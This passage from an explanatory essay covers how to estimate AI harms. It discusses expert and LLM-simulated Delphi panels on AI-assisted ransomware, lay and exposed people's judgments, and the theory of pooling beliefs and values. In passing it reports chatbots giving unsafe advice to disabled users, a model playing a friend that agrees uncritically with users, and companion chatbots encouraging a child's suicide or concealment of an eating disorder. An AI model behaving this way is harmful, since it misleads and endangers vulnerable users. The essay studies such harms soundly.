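The groups had adopted different arguments. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so success on puzzles is weak evidence of success in real attacks, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Both arguments are empirical, so an experiment comparing attackers with and without AI could help decide between them. With only five people, the pattern could be chance, but it is a good reason to split a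 panel in two whenever there are enough judges.

Discussion may have cleared up some misunderstandings. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30%. But the organisers discovered only after the workshop that two experts had misread the question, and had to remove their answers. Other experts had wondered how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or just once.

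The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), covered a whole attack. Nine experts made estimates about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The model divided the attack into ten quantities, from the number of attackers to the damage done. Each expert estimated these at five levels of AI ability, which meant about 50 estimates per round. The experts worked alone, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then worked alone again.

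The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars than about probabilities, and their disagreement about those numbers grew as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect the scales, since a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Even so, the disagreement matters because the model multiplies these quantities. If one expert's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each twice another's, the first expert's estimate of total harm is eight times as large.

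An expert who disagrees with the rest of the panel has some reason to be less certain. Murray and colleagues therefore checked whether experts gave wider ranges on the questions where their best guesses were further from the group's mean. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts seem to have taken little account of the disagreement. They may still have been right, since the outlier may be the best informed. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting estimate, even though the question was about how much AI would help attackers, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

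To pool the answers, Murray and colleagues turned each expert's ranges into probability distributions and ran many simulations. Each simulation took all its values from one expert, chosen at random with equal probability. This produces a linear pool of nine complete views of the attack and avoids the distortion caused by averaging each step before multiplying. However, an expert with very high estimates can raise the mean a lot. For total harm, the panel's mean was above the middle half of the simulated results, so the median would give a much lower estimate.

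Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but their method makes it easier to see what experts disagree about. The experts estimated damage in dollars, so they never had to say how bad a bakery's bankruptcy is compared with a leaked medical record. Their remaining disagreement is almost entirely factual, and readers can see whether it concerns the number of attackers or the cost of each attack.

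### Panels of simulated experts

A traditional three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with language models. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or former intelligence officer, and asked each for an estimate with reasons. Another copy summarised the answers without attributing them, and the five then revised their estimates. Repeating the ransomware study this way cost about $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

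Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a test of hacking skill and asked a panel to estimate it from the scores of other systems. Across three such tests, the panels' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

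That is good evidence that language models can predict how other AI systems will score, but not that Delphi works, because these panels answered in a single round and never saw one another's estimates. Their ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

The second comparison measured agreement with human panels, not accuracy. On the malware question from the March pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. A panel that closely matches Group A must therefore disagree with Group B, and nobody knows which group was right.

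On the ransomware study, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for quantities. The table shows the final medians for the most capable AI the experts considered.

| Quantity | Starting estimate | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

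Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attacks a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1. The models had the same information and gave similar reasons, such as police action limiting what criminals could do, but their estimates were very different. Murray and colleagues had also tried simulating experts with a different Claude model and found the opposite bias, with estimates of quantities up to 70% lower than the human panel's. Organisers could therefore get a high or a low figure depending on the model they chose.

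Giving a model five roles doesn't produce five independent judges. In the first round of the ransomware study, estimates from different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panels saw the feedback, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend looking for signs of uncertainty in the first-round spread and in disagreement between models, not in the final spread within a panel.

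Their records also contain an unusually clear case of conformity. One question was meant to be about the average ransom among victims who pay. The information sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that their payments average $550,000, so the second figure was the right starting point. But four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims.

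Only one expert on the Claude panel had understood the question, and its first estimate was $575,000. After the summary reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one estimate was notably higher, that expert lowered its estimate to $275,000 because, it said, it had been an outlier. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had mixed up two quantities. The feedback brought the Claude panel closer to agreement but made it less accurate, and another round would probably have made the problem worse. Lorenz and Fritz fixed it by rewording the question, after which all ten experts started within 6% of $550,000.

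Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that none of these comparisons shows that the simulated panels can estimate real harm, because no one can observe the true probability that a hypothetical attacker with a hypothetical AI will succeed. A better test would be to have simulated and human panels forecast something measurable, such as next year's reported fraud losses.

Until someone has done that, a simulated panel may be most useful as a trial run. For a few dollars, organisers can find ambiguous questions before they take up human experts' time. The trial run will miss some problems, and it may raise others that people wouldn't have, as it did with the ransom question, which the human panel had understood.

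## Judgments of the people exposed to the harm

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as highly vulnerable to nearly every risk. Organisers could also ask exposed people themselves, such as teenagers who use companion chatbots or people who have lost savings to fraud. Exposed people know things that experts don't, and they have a claim to be heard about what others do to them. Both are reasons to include their judgments, but they justify giving those judgments different weights.

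### Knowledge and standing

*DisaBench*, the study of how language models harm disabled people, gives two examples of the first reason. In one, a chatbot tells a blind person to check whether an egg is done by touching the hot pan. In the other, someone afraid to leave the house asks for everything that could go wrong outside and gets a thorough list. Standard safety tests look for slurs, threats and illegal instructions, so they would probably miss both answers. To find such failures, a Microsoft team ran five online workshops with more than 100 disabled people. When the team then tested three models, ordinary questions that weren't meant to provoke harmful answers still produced them about 14% of the time.

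Exposed people can also name harms that a panel's organisers left off their list. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 56% feared cognitive dependency on AI, a harm with no column in the rubric that Saeri and colleagues used.

The second reason is *standing*, which comes from being affected rather than from special knowledge. A teenager who would be bad at predicting next year's usage figures still has to live with the chatbot's design. *DisaBench* gave its disabled contributors an effective veto over the list of harms. The team left out any harm that the people it would affect didn't recognise as meaningful, however easy it was to measure.

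| | Weight based on knowledge | Weight based on standing |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets more | People who know more about the question | People with more at stake |
| Effect of a poor record on seed questions | Lowers the weight | None |
| Ten people with the same experience | Count for little more than one | Count as ten |
| A well-informed outsider, such as a school counsellor | High weight | Little or none |

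If three teenagers have used the same app in the same way, and their errors about its effects have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for dependent judges makes them equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. The second and third accounts therefore add little evidence, but each teenager's claim to be heard still counts in full.

Having standing because they are exposed to a harm isn't a reason to give people's forecasts extra weight. Losing her savings doesn't tell a victim how many other people will lose theirs next year. But it can be hard to tell whether a judgment deserves extra weight because of the person's standing or their knowledge. Each of the four *DisaBench* raters gave the highest scores to harms close to their own disability. They may have understood those harms better or cared more about harms to people like themselves.

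### Dread, control and fairness

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate the risks of many activities and technologies. Experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people's ratings also depended on how much dread a hazard aroused, whether people could control their exposure, and whether the people at risk shared in the benefits. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th. Lay people also thought that nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain the difference.

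Slovic argued that lay judgments reflect legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied that many of these judgments are mistaken, for example when an outcome frightens people and they pay too little attention to its probability.

Control and fairness can affect a person's severity rating by distorting their estimate of the risk or by changing how much they mind the loss. A driver who feels safe because he is holding the wheel may be wrong about his chance of crashing. Someone who would rather lose £5,000 on an investment she chose than lose it to a fraudster isn't mistaken, because she is expressing a preference. Organisers can separate the two effects by holding the outcome and its odds constant. If control or fairness still changes the rating, it is part of the person's valuation.

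### Experts and the public on the same harms

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares 5,410 US adults with experts who had written or presented papers at AI conferences. The public was more likely to be highly concerned about job loss (56% against 25%) and loss of human connection (57% against 37%). But the groups were equally concerned about bias (55% each), and experts were slightly more concerned about inaccurate information (70% against 66%). These answers reflect how likely people think a harm is as well as how severe. The public also includes people who are not exposed to a given harm. Only a third of US adults had ever used a chatbot when the survey was conducted in 2024.

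Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant rated 15 of 71 statements about AI in ten years' time, with separate ratings for likelihood and value. The value rating was how negative or positive the statement would be if it came true. The table shows average scores on a scale from −100 to 100.

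| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leads to personal loneliness | −21.6 | 25.9 | −47.9 | −43.5 |
| destroys many jobs | 56.5 | 45.7 | 2.9 | −33.5 |
| divides society | 43.8 | 42.4 | −78.1 | −40.1 |
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |

On the statement about loneliness, which is the closest to harm A (teenagers' dependence on a chatbot), the two groups disagreed mainly about whether the outcome would happen. On the statement about jobs, they roughly agreed that the outcome would happen but disagreed about how bad it would be.

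The gap over jobs may reflect different predictions rather than different values, since the experts may have expected new jobs to replace the old ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives some support for this. In the US, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. So even when a question fixes the outcome, people can imagine different consequences.

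The last row gives reason to doubt the data, because the German public rated the destruction of humanity almost exactly as negatively as personal loneliness. Few people can really believe that, and the median participant finished the survey in under ten minutes. If hurried answers pulled the public's scores towards the middle of the scale, the near-agreement between the two groups on the value of loneliness may hide a real difference. Hurried answers can't explain the gap over jobs in the same way, because the public's score there is further from zero. The experts' averages are also rough, because only about 25 experts rated each statement.

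The survey is also relevant to the argument between Slovic and Sunstein. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. A general dislike of AI may have influenced both answers, which would be a mistake, since a technology can be both useful and dangerous. But perceived risk also had nearly twice as much weight in the public's overall verdicts as in the experts' (coefficients of −0.36 and −0.20). That could be a reasonable difference in values, since people who expect to bear the risks without sharing the profits have reason to give the risks more weight.

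### Groups within the public

Differences between demographic groups tend to be small. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, chosen partly because earlier raters had disagreed about them. When a woman and a man rated how harmful they personally found an image, the woman gave the higher score with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the probability was 0.57. These probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when people rated harm to others.

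Demographic groups are also a poor substitute for exposure to the harm. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image generated from the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Some groups rated it mostly not harmful and others rated it completely harmful. But the groups were defined by age, gender and ethnicity, so the comparison can't show what people with schizophrenia thought.

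Teenagers and their parents are both exposed to harm A, in different ways. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares what they wrote on Reddit about AI companions. Teenagers mentioned benefits more often than parents did (40% versus 30%). One parent found encouragement towards suicide in a daughter's chat history, and another reported that a chatbot taught a child to hide an eating disorder. Teenagers described a friend who let a chatbot make daily decisions. People who post on Reddit aren't typical, but a panel that let either group speak for the other would lose information.

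### A hundred people, 150 requests

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) looked at individuals instead of groups. A language model rewrote 5,692 chatbot requests in 11 versions each, from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers then selected 150 requests, mostly from the middle of the range, and had 100 US adults rate every one. On the rating scale, 0 stood for a question about the weather in Seattle and 100 for a question about how to traffic children. The ratings show how harmful people found each request and how much they agreed.

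People disagreed most about requests of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects academic papers on self-harm mention most often. Requests involving crime, self-harm or harm to children got higher harm ratings, while psychological and social harm predicted lower ones. That pattern would lower harm A's rating on a panel like this one. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings.

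Raters who had experienced more abuse online, or used social media more, gave higher scores. Male, liberal and more educated raters gave lower ones. But personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Some traits mattered more for particular harms. Political affiliation, for example, slightly changed how much a risk to children raised the score. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never explain much of the variation, because most of it is between requests.

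They also tested whether one common standard could represent everyone's judgments. They gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The average error was 19.6 points out of 100. When they gave it the panel's average ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points, so using the person's own ratings reduced the error by about 23%.

Li and colleagues take this as support for AI systems that adapt to different people's views of harm. But some of the improvement may come from the model learning how high or low each person tends to score. If someone scores everything 15 points above the average, the model can learn that habit from the examples without learning anything about the person's values. Subtracting each rater's own average first would show how much of the improvement remained.

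### How a majority threshold hides a harm

A panel usually has to publish one list of harms, even when its members disagree. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) compiles its list by vote. Each rater reads a short story about a biased AI system that diagnoses disease or screens job applicants, then picks up to two harms the system might cause a given party, such as a patient. A harm goes on the list if at least half of the raters picked it. If no harm reaches half, the list includes the most frequently picked harm and any others within five percentage points of it.

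Suppose ten raters use this method for harm A.

| Harm | Raters who picked it | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep | 7 | Yes |
| Loss of friends | 4 | No |
| Loss of privacy | 3 | No |
| Wasted money | 2 | No |

Four of the ten people named loss of friends, but the list doesn't show this. If only four people had picked poor sleep instead of seven, no harm would have reached half, the two harms would have tied at four, and both would have gone on the list. So whether loss of friends appears depends on how many people picked poor sleep, even when the same four people name it.

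Something similar happened in the study. When the diagnostic model was too simple for its data, 40% of raters picked alienation of patients as a harm, but it dropped off the list because 80% had picked damage to health. When a hospital used a system in a setting it wasn't designed for, 42% picked alienation, and alienation stayed on the list because only 47% had picked the most commonly picked harm.

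Tantalaki and colleagues also publish the full counts and a second list, which restores harms that raters picked unusually often for a particular kind of bias. The second list includes alienation, which 40% had named, and "technology-facilitated violence" against the developers of a hiring system, which only 12% had picked. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that raters sometimes chose this violence category when the story contained no violence. A statistical test can identify an unusual answer but can't show whether it reflects a neglected minority view or a misunderstanding.

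A majority rule works worst when a harm falls on a minority. If the four who named loss of friends were the only raters who had ever depended on a chatbot, they would know the most about the harm and have the strongest claim to be heard. Organisers could publish every count, split by whether raters had been exposed to the harm, and ask for reasons whenever several exposed people name the same harm. Those reasons would also reveal most misreadings.

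### Asking people who aren't specialists

A vignette, like the earlier one about the fifteen-year-old and her chatbot, is easier to respond to than a request to divide 100 points among five levels of severity, which few people have ever done. Tantalaki and colleagues wrote their vignettes in plain language, addressed the reader as "you", and tried the vignettes on 30 students first. Organisers can also change one detail at a time, such as whether the girl has new friends by seventeen, to see which details people care about.

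Comparisons can replace most of the numbers. For severity, organisers can ask people which of two outcomes is worse and adjust one until the answer changes. If a mother would give up £2,000 to spare her daughter that year but not £10,000, her valuation lies between the two. Because £2,000 means more to a poor family than to a rich one, it helps to repeat the exercise with something other than money, such as weeks of illness. Counting how many people choose each outcome as worse is quicker but doesn't show how much worse they think it is. If everyone thinks losing a friend is worse than losing a phone, the result is 100%, whether they think it slightly worse or far worse. For likelihood, people can say how many of 100 daily users at their school they expect to stop seeing friends.

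People need a briefing before they can judge some questions. A deliberative panel can provide one. It works much like the IDEA protocol, except that participants also question witnesses who disagree with each other. Starting from participants' own experience, rather than a briefing, is better for finding harms that nobody has listed. The students in the *ECHO* study attended a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm before they rated anything, which gave them a shared vocabulary but also taught them the organisers' categories. *DisaBench* first had workshop participants describe failures they had experienced, then built categories from those accounts.

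The people most exposed are often the hardest to recruit. If 5% of a chatbot's teenage users are dependent on it, a random panel of 20 users has a 36% chance of including none of them. Open invitations bring in people who already have strong views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a talk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60%. The median was 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in an earlier survey. Recruiting through an organisation also misses people. *DisaBench* recruited its workshop participants through a disability employee network, which would miss disabled people whom biased hiring had kept out of work.

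For harm B (AI-written savings fraud), organisers could recruit through banks and victim-support groups and offer to meet in person, since someone who has just lost their savings to a convincing message may ignore an emailed invitation. For harm A, they could recruit through schools and youth clubs, though requiring parents' consent may exclude the teenagers who hide their use. If organisers make half the panel dependent users, they should scale the weight of those answers back to 5% when estimating what happens to a typical user. They needn't do this when deciding whose objections deserve a reply.

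### What participants may miss

People usually object to lay judges because they lack information, and there is good evidence that they do. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts venting or asking for advice. When the model played a close friend, it agreed more with the writer's view of events and offered fewer other ways to see them. Lay raters, by majority vote, spotted only 60% of the cases where two clinically trained raters both found this kind of agreement. The lay raters also rated the friend's replies about as helpful as a therapist's. A lonely teenager may likewise feel supported by replies that make things worse.

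This is a reason to give less weight to users' judgments of how a chatbot affects them, at least until they have been briefed on what to look for, but it doesn't reduce their standing. Training doesn't settle how severe a harm is either, since the psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues disagreed most about the high-severity cases.

### Wording and the choice of who counts

Lay answers also shift with the wording. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), 79% of people who rated AI-generated images gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. These ratings may be consistent, because people may sincerely believe that others are easier to hurt. But if a panel is asked only "how harmful is this?", some people will rate harm to themselves and some will rate harm to others. Organisers can give different wordings to randomly chosen halves of the panel and publish both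 results. If harm A ranks above harm B under one wording and below it under the other, the ratings don't establish which is more severe. Specialists need the same check, since their forecasts of AI catastrophe also changed between versions of a question.

The hardest objection to answer is that organisers decide who counts as affected, which sets hidden weights just as recruiting an expert panel does. In the *ECHO* study, GPT-4 drafted the list of affected parties, and Tantalaki and colleagues cut it to four for each setting. For diagnosis they kept patients, marginalised patient groups, developers and the healthcare institution, which left out nurses and patients' families. A group of 251 students, mostly in computer science, judged the harm to all four, and ChatGPT's vote was included for every story. The researchers accept that students can't replace people who hold those roles.

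For the main study in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), researchers interviewed eight parents and 13 child psychology experts, but no teenagers. The parents wanted broad limits, with notifications about topics such as sex, drugs and bullying. The experts paid more attention to patterns over time and would alert parents only in a crisis. Teenagers might have objected to both approaches, or asked who else would read the notifications.

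Any list of affected people favours some interests over others. Harm A affects the dependent teenager, the friends she stops seeing, and the many users who enjoy the chatbot and would lose something if a regulator restricted it. Organisers can let participants nominate missing groups, publish the final list with reasons, and recalculate the ranking without each disputed group. If harm A outranks harm B only when parents are on the panel, the organisers should report this with the ranking.

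## What pooling does when the judges hold different values

Ana and Ben agree that harm B, AI-written savings fraud, is a greater risk than harm A, teenagers' dependence on a chatbot. Each gave B a score of 2.0 (likelihood times severity) and A a score of 1.6. But if the organisers average the likelihoods, average the severities and multiply the averages, harm A ranks first.

### How averaging reverses a shared ranking

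| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Ben | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Average first, then multiply | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 |
| Multiply first, then average | 1.6 | 2.0 |

To see why, write each judge's likelihood as the panel's average plus a deviation, and do the same for severity. Multiply the two and average over the judges. The terms with only one deviation cancel, because deviations from an average add up to zero. This leaves:

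mean of products = product of means + covariance

The covariance is the average of each judge's likelihood deviation times their severity deviation. On harm A, Ana is 0.3 above the average likelihood and 3 below the average severity, and Ben is the reverse. Both products are −0.9, so the covariance is −0.9, and 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6. On harm B the judges gave the same answers, so the covariance is zero.

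Averaging first discards which likelihood goes with which severity. If one judge had given a likelihood of 0.8 and a severity of 8, and the other 0.2 and 2, their scores would be 6.4 and 0.4, with a mean of 3.4, but the product of the averages would still be 2.5.

Multiplying first always preserves a ranking that every judge shares, because a harm that every judge scores higher also has the higher mean. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues can't produce the reversal, because its 100-point questions combined likelihood and severity before anyone pooled the answers.

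But Ana and Ben agree on 1.6 for opposite reasons, so new evidence could easily end their agreement. Suppose a study persuades both that the likelihood of harm A is 0.5, halfway between their first answers. Ana's score for harm A falls to 1.0 and Ben's rises to 4.0, so they now disagree about which harm is worse. The mean of their scores rises from 1.6 to 2.5 and harm A moves into first place, although the panel's average likelihood hasn't changed.

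### Why the reason for the gap matters

The right figure depends on why Ana gave a severity of 2 and Ben gave 8. Suppose they disagree only about the facts, with Ana expecting a few bad months and Ben expecting years of isolation. Each judge's probability and severity then belong together as one forecast, and an organiser who thinks the two forecasts are equally likely to be right should expect a harm of 1.6. Averaging the probabilities and severities separately before multiplying gives 2.5, because it also counts two forecasts that neither judge made: an 80% chance of a grave harm (6.4) and a 20% chance of a mild one (0.4).

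Now suppose the judges differ only in their values. Both expect a year of withdrawal followed by recovery, but Ben thinks this matters much more. Ana's forecast need not depend on her values, so an organiser could consistently accept her 80% and Ben's view of a lost year. All four combinations of forecast and valuation are then reasonable. If the organisers give equal weight to both forecasts and to both valuations, 2.5 is the right figure.

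Harm B therefore comes first if Ana and Ben disagree about consequences, and harm A comes first if they disagree about values. (The factual case is less tidy if Ana might be right about how often the harm occurs and Ben about how long it lasts. The mixed forecasts would then deserve some weight, which would move the figure towards 2.5.)

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa described this kind of reversal in 1968, using a panel of experts. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* gives a version with two people who both prefer the second of two options. One rates the options at 4.4 and 5.0, and the other at 4.1 and 6.9. Averaging their probabilities and their valuations separately gives the first option a score of 6.0 and the second 4.45.

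### What the theorems prove

Economists call the rule that a group should adopt any ranking all its members share the *Pareto principle*. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a strong result from a version of it. Harsanyi assumed that:

1. each member, and the group as a whole, ranks options by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are;
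2. everyone agrees on the probabilities;
3. the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are.

It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If we treat severity as utility with the sign reversed, judges who agree on every likelihood and differ only in their values can pool their severity scores with a weighted sum. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the weights are equal, or even positive.

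Pooling runs into problems when the judges differ in their beliefs as well as their values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, assumed that a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option if every member prefers another. They proved that a group can meet all these conditions only by making one member a dictator over beliefs, whose probabilities become the group's.

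*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) derives a similar result from Leonard Savage's axioms, the standard account of rational choice when people have their own probabilities. If the members and the group all obey those axioms, the Pareto principle makes one member a dictator who sets either the group's probabilities or its values. A stronger version of the principle also requires the group to side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects. No rule can satisfy that version unless the members have identical probabilities or identical values. These results assume that nobody's probabilities or values are a weighted combination of other people's. Without that assumption, other rules may exist.

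Ana and Ben show where the dictator comes from. Give Ana a share *w* of the weight on both likelihood and severity, and Ben the rest. Then:

pooled score for harm A = 1.6 + 3.6 × *w* × (1 − *w*)

This stays below harm B's 2.0 only if one judge has more than 87% of the weight. If both had rated harm B at 1.7, one judge would need more than 97%. As the two harms' scores get closer, the weight one judge needs approaches 100%. A rule of this kind can therefore preserve every possible shared ranking only if one judge has all the weight.

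Representing the judges' views differently doesn't easily resolve the conflict. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that when people hold a set of possible probabilities instead of a single figure, a variant of the Pareto principle still conflicts with respecting their tastes, even if everyone holds the same set. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, lets the value of an outcome depend on circumstances, as when money matters less to someone who is about to die. The paradox disappears if this dependence is unrestricted, but then a person's choices no longer reveal their probabilities. When Mongin added enough structure to recover the probabilities, versions of the impossibility returned.

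### When a shared ranking should count

The alternative is to give up the Pareto principle, at least in part. Mongin argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) that agreement carries no authority when people have conflicting reasons for it. In the paper's example, a poor country could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the traditional way of life will disappear, and welcomes this. The other group treasures the traditional way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two groups' reasons are incompatible.

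Mongin argues that someone deciding for the group needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one, so the decision-maker must look at the members' reasons. If these conflict, they don't support the shared conclusion, though they don't support the opposite one either. The reasons can conflict even when everyone is certain of the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group might support it for the first effect while regretting the second, and the other might do the reverse.

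Experts on AI risk may also agree for different reasons. In the Delphi study, the panel rated governments and regulators as highly responsible for most risks. One expert wrote that it "ultimately falls on them to protect the public", which is a view about duty. Another thought governments essential "until incentives are aligned to the public interest", which depends partly on how companies behave. If companies' incentives improved, only the second expert would have a reason to lower the rating. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of severity.

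Climate economics has a clearer case. *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023) surveyed philosophers about the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. The philosophers strongly supported a rate of 2% a year, which most economists also back. But the two groups disagreed about how climate policy should account for the ethics of welfare across generations. The survey included only 29 philosophers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

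*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. If each is 85% sure of winning, he expects to gain 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, so both want to fight. But they can't both be right about their chances. If we average their valuations, the duel scores (1 − 5)/2 = −2 whoever wins.

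Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict the Pareto principle to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If all the members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of the members' values. The score of 2.5 for harm A came from this calculation with equal weights. Ana and Ben disagree about the likelihood of harm A, so the restricted principle allows the panel to reverse their shared ranking.

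Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The group must then pool values linearly and beliefs geometrically, which for beliefs means using the logarithmic pool. The result for Ana and Ben stays the same, because the logarithmic pool of 0.8 and 0.2 is also 0.5.

Metschl considers the restricted principle radical because it ignores shared rankings whenever beliefs differ. Two other proposals would respect some of these rankings. The philosopher Isaac Levi would respect a shared ranking if each member would keep it under every other member's probabilities. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) requires only that some single set of probabilities could justify the ranking for everyone.

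| When a shared ranking binds the group | The duel | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Always (Pareto principle) | Binding | Binding |
| When members agree on the probabilities (restricted Pareto) | Not binding | Not binding |
| When each member would keep it under the others' probabilities (Levi) | Not binding | Not binding, because Ben would put harm A first if he accepted Ana's 80% |
| When one set of probabilities could justify it for everyone (no-betting) | Not binding | Binding, because both would put harm B first if harm A had a 20% likelihood |

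The last row shows that Ana and Ben differ from the duellists. Both judges would still put harm B first at any likelihood for harm A below 25%, whereas no single forecast could make both duellists want to fight. If Ana and Ben disagree about severity because their values differ, the organisers should find out whether the likelihood is above or below 25% before deciding how much weight to give the shared ranking.

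Agreement about probabilities can also mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted principle may commit a group to a choice that all its members would reject if they pooled their private information. In an example of Mongin's, 10% of the balls in an urn are white, and two judges each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. A judge who draws white gives "even" a 10% chance, because it requires the other judge to have drawn white too. But if both judges say 10%, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even. A linear pool would still give it 10%. Judges should therefore share their evidence before organisers treat their agreement as informative.

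### Majority votes that go in circles

Organisers who distrust averages might let the judges vote on each pair of harms instead. Suppose three judges rank three fixed outcomes, so the judges differ only in their values.

| Judge | Worst | Second | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A teenager's lost year of friendships | £5,000 lost to fraud | Leaked medical records |
| Second | £5,000 lost to fraud | Leaked medical records | A teenager's lost year of friendships |
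| Third | Leaked medical records | A teenager's lost year of friendships | £5,000 lost to fraud |

Two of the three judges think the lost year is worse than the fraud, two think the fraud is worse than the leak, and two think the leak is worse than the lost year. Each judge's ranking is consistent, but the majority's ranking is circular.

If the organisers hold two votes, first between two of the harms and then between the one voted worse and the third, whoever sets the order decides the result. The harm left out of the first vote always comes out worst, as the leak does when the first vote is between the lost year and the fraud.

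The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule removes the problem in general. As Metschl explains, when there are three or more options, a rule that accepts any set of individual rankings, follows unanimous rankings, and compares two options using only the judges' rankings of those two must make one judge a dictator. A particular panel may have no cycle, especially if its judges have similar values.

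Voting on facts and values separately creates another difficulty. Martini and Sprenger describe a "discursive dilemma" in which majorities accept an argument's premises but reject its conclusion. It could arise for harm A like this:

| Judge | Is harm A likely? | If it is likely, should the regulator restrict companion chatbots? | Should the regulator restrict them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
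| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

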